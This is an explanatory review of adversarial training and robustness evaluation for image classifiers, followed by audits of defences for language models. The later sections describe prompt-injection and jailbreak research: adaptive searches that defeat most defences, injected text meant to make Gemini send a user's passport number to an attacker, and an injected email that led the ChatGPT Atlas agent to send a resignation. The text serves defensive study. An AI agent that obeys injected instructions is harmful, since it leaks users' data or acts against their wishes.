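A model trained against a weak search can do very well on the inputs that search produces and still fail on those found by a longer search. In the clearest experiments, a photograph classifier lost all its robustness within one pass through the training data, while its accuracy under the attack used in training doubled. Training against several steps of PGD prevents this at the usual budgets, although robustness still declines if training goes on too long. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2020. Later networks have reached higher accuracies, but recent work still studies the failures found in these experiments.

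### A hundred thousand restarts

The hardness theorems do not establish how PGD behaves on trained networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of test images, starting from 100,000 random points in the box for each, and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, so the runs had found many different local maxima, but the losses there were close together, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

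The experiment limits what share of starts could lead to a higher maximum on those images. If one start in 33,000 led to such a maximum, 100,000 starts would find it 95 per cent of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, however, that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist.

Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they cause an error, because a slightly higher loss may be enough to change the label. In the same work, for example, a digit classifier trained against PGD kept 93.2 per cent accuracy under one run of 40 steps, but 89.3 per cent under 20 runs of 100 steps each. The single run missed more than a third of the errors that the longer search found.

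A learner also needs more capacity to train against a strong adversary. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, though they could learn the task without an adversary. Wider networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

### Label leaking

Before PGD became standard, researchers mostly trained against a single gradient step, because using more steps on large data sets took too much computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, did this with Inception v3, a large classifier, on the thousand categories of ImageNet. After training against the fast gradient sign method, the network correctly classified 76.6 per cent of unaltered images and between 86.2 and 88.7 per cent of attacked ones, depending on the perturbation budget, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

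Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so the pattern of pixel changes depends on that label. A single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it.

They then switched to a step towards the label that the network considered least likely. This fixed the leak, because the step doesn't use the correct label. Accuracy on attacked images was now 72.0 to 73.4 per cent, a little below the 77.3 per cent on unaltered images, which is plausible for a fairly robust network. But the adversarially trained network wasn't robust, because when they repeated the same kind of step many times with a budget of 16, it got only 1.5 per cent of images right, compared with 0.7 per cent for an ordinary network.

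Hiding the correct label from the attack may not stop the leak. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed the effect in attacks that did not use the label, and suggested that a small step along the gradient can lower the loss of a network trained this way.

### A learner that weakens its adversary

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a learner can achieve a low loss against a one-step adversary in two ways, which training rewards equally. It can become robust throughout the box of allowed perturbations, or it can change the shape of its loss near each image so that the gradient no longer leads to inputs with high loss.

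One pixel is enough to show the second solution. Let the adversary choose a change $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and suppose the loss is

$$L(\delta)=1+0.5\,\delta-1.5\,\delta^3 .$$

At $\delta=0$ the loss is 1 and the slope is positive, so a full single step goes to $\delta=1$, where the loss is 0. This is lower than the loss on the unaltered image, as in label leaking. PGD with small steps from $\delta=0$ stops near $\delta=1/3$, where the loss is 1.11. The true maximum is 2, at $\delta=-1$. PGD reaches it only if it starts below $-1/3$, which happens one time in three with a uniformly random start.

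Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of gradient masking in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the loss from a single step with the loss from an iterative attack, which they used in place of the unknown maximum. The single-step loss was 19 per cent of the iterative loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7 per cent on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the loss was not simply flat around the images.

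A small random step was enough to get past the masking. The one-step attack caused errors on 26.6 per cent of images. When Tramèr and colleagues used half the budget for a random step and then took a gradient step from the new point, the error rate rose to 64.8 per cent. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3 per cent, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

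Attacks computed on a different, undefended network caused an error rate of 36.3 per cent, also higher than the rate for attacks that used the trained network's own gradient. One-step attacks computed on the trained network fooled another classifier 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack itself weaker, because if the network had only learned to resist strong attacks, the images should still have fooled the other classifier as often.

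As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training attacks from other networks whose weights were fixed, so the learner could not influence their strength. The highest error rate under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 40.8 to about 34 per cent. An attacker with access to the learner's weights could still fool the learner by using several steps or a random first step. The method therefore reduces the masking but doesn't give the learner a strong adversary.

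### Catastrophic overfitting

The bend in the loss can develop during training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that training against a single-step attack often works for many epochs (passes through the data) and then fails abruptly, which they named catastrophic overfitting.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed a run of single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. Up to about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 per cent above the loss under the single step, so the single step was nearly as effective as PGD, which takes more computation. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero. Accuracy under the single step rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent, so robustness would have appeared to double to anyone who monitored only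 the attack used in training.

The single step finds the worst-case input exactly if the loss is linear inside the box, as it did for the linear classifier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network is to this condition with *gradient alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big].$$

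The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. In the one-pixel example it is −1/3, because the slope has the opposite sign over two thirds of the range. During the collapse on CIFAR-10, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

They then reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. A tiny random change to the image switched on many ReLU units, so the gradient at the changed image passed through different units than at the original. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment between the two gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

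The same analysis helps explain why the method works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random starting weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and their deep network started at 0.85. A single step is therefore a good way to search for worst-case inputs early in training, but it can become unreliable later.

The cause of that move is still unsettled. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the attack's pattern as a trigger that the network overfits, like the trigger of a planted backdoor. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost nearly all the features it had used for more than one class. These accounts may describe the same event at different levels, and neither conflicts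 with the loss of local linearity.

### Remedies and their cost

Wong and colleagues compared several versions of the inner search on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, all on one graphics card. They tested each trained network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Inner search during training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
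| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

"Free" training uses each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights, and repeats every batch eight times. Seven-step PGD needs four times as many gradient computations per batch as one-step training, and here it also ran for 40 epochs instead of 30.

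In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training with one step from a random start matched the 45.8 per cent that Mądry and colleagues had reported in 2017, but PGD training with the same modern recipe did 4.6 points better. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that one step is as effective as PGD and that a defender doesn't need a strong adversary during training. One-step training did produce real robustness. On small digit classifiers with a budget of 0.1, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues certified 96.8 per cent of images after one-step training and 96.7 per cent after PGD training.

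Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every change found by PGD to a corner of the box, where each colour value moves by the full budget. Robustness stayed about the same (50.6 per cent, against 50.5 for ordinary PGD). This is evidence against Wong and colleagues' explanation that the random start worked because it exposed the learner to more varied changes. If variety mattered, restricting the changes to corners should have reduced robustness.

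They argued instead that the random start shortens the change. For a budget $\varepsilon$ and a step $\alpha$, its typical length as a fraction of the full corner-to-centre distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac12 r^2-\tfrac16 r^3},\qquad r=\alpha/\varepsilon .$$

With a step of 10 and a budget of 8, this fraction is 0.89, equivalent to moving every value by about 7. A shorter change keeps the search closer to the image, where the linear approximation is better. With a step of 16, the setting that collapsed in the table, the fraction is 1 and the advantage disappears. When training stopped before either network collapsed, a step of 7 without a random start gave 45.4 per cent accuracy under PGD, against 45.6 per cent with the random start.

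A random start therefore only delays the collapse to a larger budget. In the experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, it raised the largest usable budget from 6 to 9, and at 10 accuracy under PGD was zero. Early stopping takes little compute, since testing one batch of training images with five PGD steps after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse. But it leaves the network only partly trained, which is why accuracy on unaltered images is only 71.1 per cent in the table. At a budget of 16, one-step training with a random start and early stopping reached 22.2 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7 per cent for ten-step training.

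Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the learner's loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32. Because the penalty depends on a gradient, training has to differentiate that gradient again, so it took about three times as long as plain one-step training. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reported better results in half of GradAlign's training time by aligning the network's output scores instead of its gradients. They also found that adding noise to the images could replace the alignment penalty.

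Taking more steps is the most direct remedy, but it also requires the most computation. Even then, two-step PGD and "free" training collapsed at large enough budgets. The collapse also depends on the data. On ImageNet, plain one-step training did not collapse at budgets of 2 and 4, and at 6 only the version with a random start collapsed, after three epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so that reversal may be due to chance.

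*SORA* (2026) groups recent methods for making the search faster into those that add randomness, those that adapt the step size, and those that penalise the learner. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) penalises abnormal examples, on which the inner search lowers the loss instead of raising it. With the largest of four budgets on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, one-step training with added noise ended at zero accuracy under a strong set of attacks. The penalty prevented this collapse, but accuracy was still only 3.5 per cent, and ten-step PGD training, which needs more computation, reached only 4.1 per cent.

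### Robust overfitting

Even with a strong search, a classifier can gradually get worse at resisting attacks on new images as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and tracked the error rate on attacked test images. It fell to 43.2 per cent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4 per cent by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4, it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

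Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. The adversary was still finding strong attacks, but the learner's gains on training images no longer carried over to new ones. Attacking the training images with PGD distinguishes the two kinds of overfitting. After a catastrophic collapse, accuracy under this attack is near zero even on the training images, whereas in robust overfitting it keeps improving on the training images while test accuracy declines. A remedy for one may not help with the other. GradAlign prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, but robustness on test images still got slightly worse with longer training.

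The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. Smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks and standard regularisation did no better than this when training ran to the end. Extra unlabelled data helped at some epochs, but results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

Rice and colleagues' result also changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, had reported an error rate of 43.4 per cent, which looked like a large improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched that rate with PGD training by stopping it at the right moment. When they continued training TRADES, its error rate rose to 50.6 per cent. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes the best figures slightly optimistic, but both methods benefited from this.

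### The adversary's target

So far the adversary has tried to maximise the learner's loss, usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. But designers care about whether the predicted label is wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that this yes-or-no quantity has no useful gradient, so training substitutes a smooth loss for both players.

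Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argued that replacing classification error with cross-entropy is sound for the learner but not for the adversary. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the learner limits the error by lowering the bound. The adversary tries to raise the bound, but a higher bound does not guarantee an error.

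Suppose there are three possible labels and the adversary can choose between two altered images:

| | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | right |
| Image B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

An adversary that maximises cross-entropy picks image A, and the network passes the test even though image B would have fooled it. A better target is the margin by which the best wrong label beats the correct one. If $z_j$ is the network's score for label $j$, the game becomes

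$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big],\qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big).$$

The maximum of the adversary's objective is positive exactly when some allowed input causes an error. The learner still minimises cross-entropy rather than the adversary's objective, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The algorithm, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10, that means nine searches per image instead of one.

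Robey and colleagues concluded that the usual formulation voids all guarantees about the trained network's robustness. With an exact search, though, it still seems guaranteed that no allowed input can cause an error if the highest cross-entropy loss in the box is below 0.69. When the network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. This guarantee helps only with images on which the network is already very robust, and PGD can't certify the highest loss.

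In experiments with image classifiers, the new attack matched and sometimes beat the best existing ones. The networks trained with it did not show robust overfitting, but they were only about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. Correcting the adversary's target therefore seems to improve the search and stabilise long training runs, without removing whatever limits robust accuracy. The absence of robust overfitting is harder to explain if too little data is the only cause of robust overfitting, which suggests that the choice of training attacks also contributes.

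### Robust accuracy since 2024

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the robust networks correctly classify 27 to 64 per cent of images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 82 to 94 per cent of unaltered images. Among matched networks of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

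The best results are higher than that sample suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), compared with the 45.8 per cent of 2017. They fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data, much of it synthetic. The curves level off near 90 per cent, and further gains require so much computation that the group considered it impractical to get far beyond 74 per cent by scaling alone.

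Later scaling work has not tested this prediction directly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) evaluates supervised, contrastive and self-supervised networks on tests that include random perturbations, geometric masks and inserted objects. These tests don't search for the worst input in a box, so their results are not comparable with accuracy under AutoAttack.

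Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. So at a budget of 8, part of the remaining error seems to come from the set of allowed changes, and a larger network is unlikely to remove it.

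## New attacks on finished defences

The people who publish a defence usually choose the attack used to test it, so a weak attack can make the defence look stronger than it is. In four large audits between 2018 and 2025, other researchers attacked finished defences for image classifiers and language models again. They found nearly every defence less robust than its designers had reported, and many far less. The best networks trained against PGD lost only a few points. For commercial products, the evidence comes mostly from the developers, and outsiders can repeat little of it.

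### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the defences in nine papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Because they used this rule instead of picking easy targets, their results give a fair picture of what the conference published.

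Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design leaves the adversary without a useful gradient. The designers had built in this gradient masking, sometimes unintentionally, whereas the Inception v3 network in the previous section had learned it during training. Some defences round or encode the image, an operation with no usable slope. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes each time the adversary computes it. Still others pass the image through a very long computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

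| Defence | Images | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Two of the other three fell to 0 and 5 per cent. The third, which uses a generative network to clean up handwritten digits, kept 55 per cent.

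Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, using a search adapted to the encoding, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. A better search reduced this to 30 per cent, while plain PGD training gives about 50 per cent at the same budget. The encoding therefore made the network less robust, because it weakened the adversary used in training.

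The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack. The reported accuracy of cascade adversarial training was only 16 per cent, at about half the perturbation budget, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15 per cent.

### Signs of a failed search

An adversary with more freedom can always copy one with less, so it should never do worse. When it does, the search has failed. Athalye and colleagues turned this into five warning signs:

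- A one-step attack causes more errors than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that cannot see the network's gradients, such as one transferred from another network, causes more errors than a direct attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time. Without a limit, the adversary could replace the image with a picture of something else.
- Random draws from the box find failures that the gradient search missed.
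- A larger budget causes no more errors, even though the larger box contains every input in the smaller one.

In the previous section's one-pixel example, a random draw from the box has a one in six chance of beating the result PGD finds when it starts from the unaltered image. Ten draws would therefore have an 84 per cent chance of exposing the failed search.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding had reported such a sign. In its own tests, accuracy fell to 67 per cent on images prepared against a different network, but only to 80 per cent under the direct attack.

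A sign of this kind proves that the search missed something, but a network can show none of the five signs and still appear robust because of a poor gradient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised other researchers for treating the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

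### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after that defence is finished. Almost no defence papers tested against one in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether defences tested this way could withstand new attacks. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome.

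All thirteen defences were substantially less accurate under attack than their papers had claimed, and most did no better than a baseline network without the defence. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and in the thirteenth they did not reply. The new attacks used only known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, so Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way designers tested their defences. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

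In several evaluations, even a perfect search would have failed because the adversary was maximising the wrong quantity, a problem already familiar from cross-entropy.

Many researchers claimed that adding adversarial training made their defences stronger, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone. For example, ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers reported 52.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. When other researchers tested this combination later, its accuracy was 26.3 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the weakness to a weak adversary during training, the same fault as in thermometer encoding.

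No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defence needs its own analysis.

### AutoAttack

The later test of ME-Net came from Croce and Hein (2020), who tried to automate as much as possible. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth makes random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

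Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for 8 of those. The result for the remaining network differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In nine tests of randomised defences, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than reported every time, by more than 10 points in seven.

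The highest reported accuracies were the least reliable. Among the 25 networks in the main comparison on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the top five reported accuracies ranged from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. Four of these fell by between 24 and 40 points under the new attacks. This would be expected if some of the original evaluations were much too weak, because a weak evaluation inflates a network's reported accuracy and so raises its rank.

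Results from one CIFAR-10 network show why AutoAttack needs more than one attack. The network's accuracy was 81.3 per cent on unaltered images and 79.7 per cent under the version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, so it looked almost perfectly robust. The other version, which maximises a rescaled margin between labels, cut its accuracy to 41.2 per cent. The first version did so little because the network was so confident that rounding reduced nearly all of the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its answers.

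Restarts, the usual remedy for local peaks, would not have fixed this, because a gradient that is zero almost everywhere gives the search no direction from almost any starting point. A different kind of search is needed. On a network with an activation function designed to destroy gradient information, the two versions of PGD left 40.0 and 32.3 per cent accuracy, and the search for the smallest change found nothing. Random changes left only 20.4 per cent. This is the second of the warning signs, and a tester who had relied on gradients alone would have missed many of the failures.

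Attacks also complement each other when they work about equally well. On another network, two attacks left 29.7 and 29.1 per cent accuracy, but the attacks failed on different images. All four attacks together reduced accuracy to 26.9 per cent. The tester should therefore take the worst result for each image and then average over the images.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which is compatible with the view that each defence also needs a tailored attack. A shared test makes networks comparable. By 2022 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had used AutoAttack to assess more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each model, the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found with another attack.

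### The image classifiers that held up

In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, the ten networks with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack had lost at most 4.6 points from their published figures. Ranking networks by their accuracy under attack favours those that lost little, so these small losses don't mean that a typical published figure was accurate. But nearly all the best networks used some form of adversarial training, and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0 per cent, only 3 points below its published figure. Several defences that were reported to beat it turned out to be much weaker.

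A better search could still lower these figures, but one network in the audit has a proven lower bound. The digit classifier that did best on MNIST is proven to be safe from any change of up to 0.3 per pixel on at least 93.32 per cent of test images. Its designers had measured 96.38 per cent with their own attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96 per cent, so a better search could lower it by at most another 0.64 points. The CIFAR-10 networks have no such bound.

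The choice of targets also limits what these results show. Croce and Hein could test a network only if its designers had released it, supplied it on request or published enough code to retrain it, and several designers did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence per idea, so their thirteen failures out of thirteen don't give a failure rate for the field. They did not conclude that the ideas were worthless, because nobody had yet tested them well enough to know.

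### Twelve defences for language models

Attacks on language models usually take one of two forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for the user. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-tested twelve defences against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

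The team attacked each defence with the method that seemed most likely to work, such as reinforcement learning, a language model that rewrote earlier attempts, or human contestants. They checked the successful attacks by hand because the models that usually judge such tests can be fooled too.

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. The table compares a fixed attack text from AgentDojo with an automated search of up to 800 queries.

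| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
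| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection, although the search succeeded against it in 75 per cent of cases.

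PIGuard reduced the search's success rate on Gemini more than any other defence, but it also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the model completed. Some defences did help GPT-5 Mini, such as spotlighting, which lowered the success rate from 75 to 47 per cent without reducing the number of tasks completed. More searching might overcome these defences, because the search ran only once per scenario, its results varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

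Three of the twelve defences had fine-tuned the model on attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 per cent of the time, while attacks found by the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with the early failures of adversarial training on images. In their view, only training that keeps searching for new attacks on the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covers.

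All twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues audited failed, and all twelve rely at some point on a model recognising or ignoring an attack. They left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, so the result doesn't extend to every type of defence. In most of their scenarios, an injected instruction can't change such a plan, and the attack is bound to fail. But an agent with a fixed plan can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

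### People against automated search

A short program that follows gradients finds failures in image classifiers far better than a person can, but in 2025 people were still better at finding failures in language models. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios had also been targets of the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

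The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search had a single run without restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the search did better than the other two. But participants' effort varied between scenarios, so this comparison is also imperfect. The firmest conclusion is that the search missed failures in nearly a third of the scenarios where failures certainly existed, so the contest serves as a test with known answers on full-sized models.

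The contest also shows that a defence with a low attack success rate per attempt can still fail against repeated attempts. Only 0.2 per cent of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini protected by prompt sandwiching. If attempts were independent, 500 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

### Gemini and injected instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed reports by a developer on its own model. It describes how Google DeepMind used automated searches to produce thousands of successful injections against Gemini. The company paired each injection with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected instruction. It then fine-tuned the model on these pairs and trained it further with reinforcement learning to produce Gemini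 2.5.

They then ran three searches against the new model. In each test, the injected text was meant to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker, through an email or a calendar event. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
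| Actor-critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons. But an attacker can choose the search that works best, and the highest success rate fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. Training almost eliminated successful attacks written in random-looking text, but the best attack in ordinary language still worked nearly every time with the calendar, a tool the model had not seen in training.

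Before running these searches, Shi and colleagues had tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one. Shi and colleagues write that, without the new searches, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

The searches may be too weak. In an earlier test on Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences against each of the three searches. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks prepared against the undefended model worked better than attacks optimised against the defended one. This is the same warning sign as for image classifiers, and Shi and colleagues suspect a similar cause, that the defended model gives the search misleading feedback. The success rates in the table are therefore best read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

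Adding a defence outside the model made a larger difference. A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success in the calendar test to 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

The figures do not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made it easier to attack in natural language. If so, the training did more than the table shows. The tests also used the model without the safeguards Google adds in its products, so the rates don't apply to what users encounter.

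### ChatGPT Atlas and Claude

Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker built from a language model and trained by reinforcement learning. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can test it on a simulated copy of the browser agent and see how the agent reasons and acts. OpenAI then adversarially trains the deployed agent on attacks that succeed, giving priority to those the agent currently handles worst.

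OpenAI reported that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and that it could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, an injected email caused the agent to send the user's resignation instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. In December 2025 the company gave all Atlas users a version of the agent trained against the new attacks.

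OpenAI gives no success rates for attacks before or after this training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. They also can't repeat the search with the same access, because OpenAI's attacker sees the agent's private reasoning, which the company does not disclose to external users. That access should make the internal search stronger than an outsider's, but it could still miss attacks that an outsider would find. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be completely solved. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which develops another browser, had warned in published research that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

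Anthropic has invited outsiders to attack its constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. The classifiers are trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In early 2025 the company reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for a reward of up to 15,000 dollars. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions.

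The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public that February. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This shows that a successful bounty programme can establish little about the next version, which may give up some robustness to become usable and so needs a new search. The result does not show that the first group searched badly, because the two versions differed.

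## Trained opponents in games and simulated worlds

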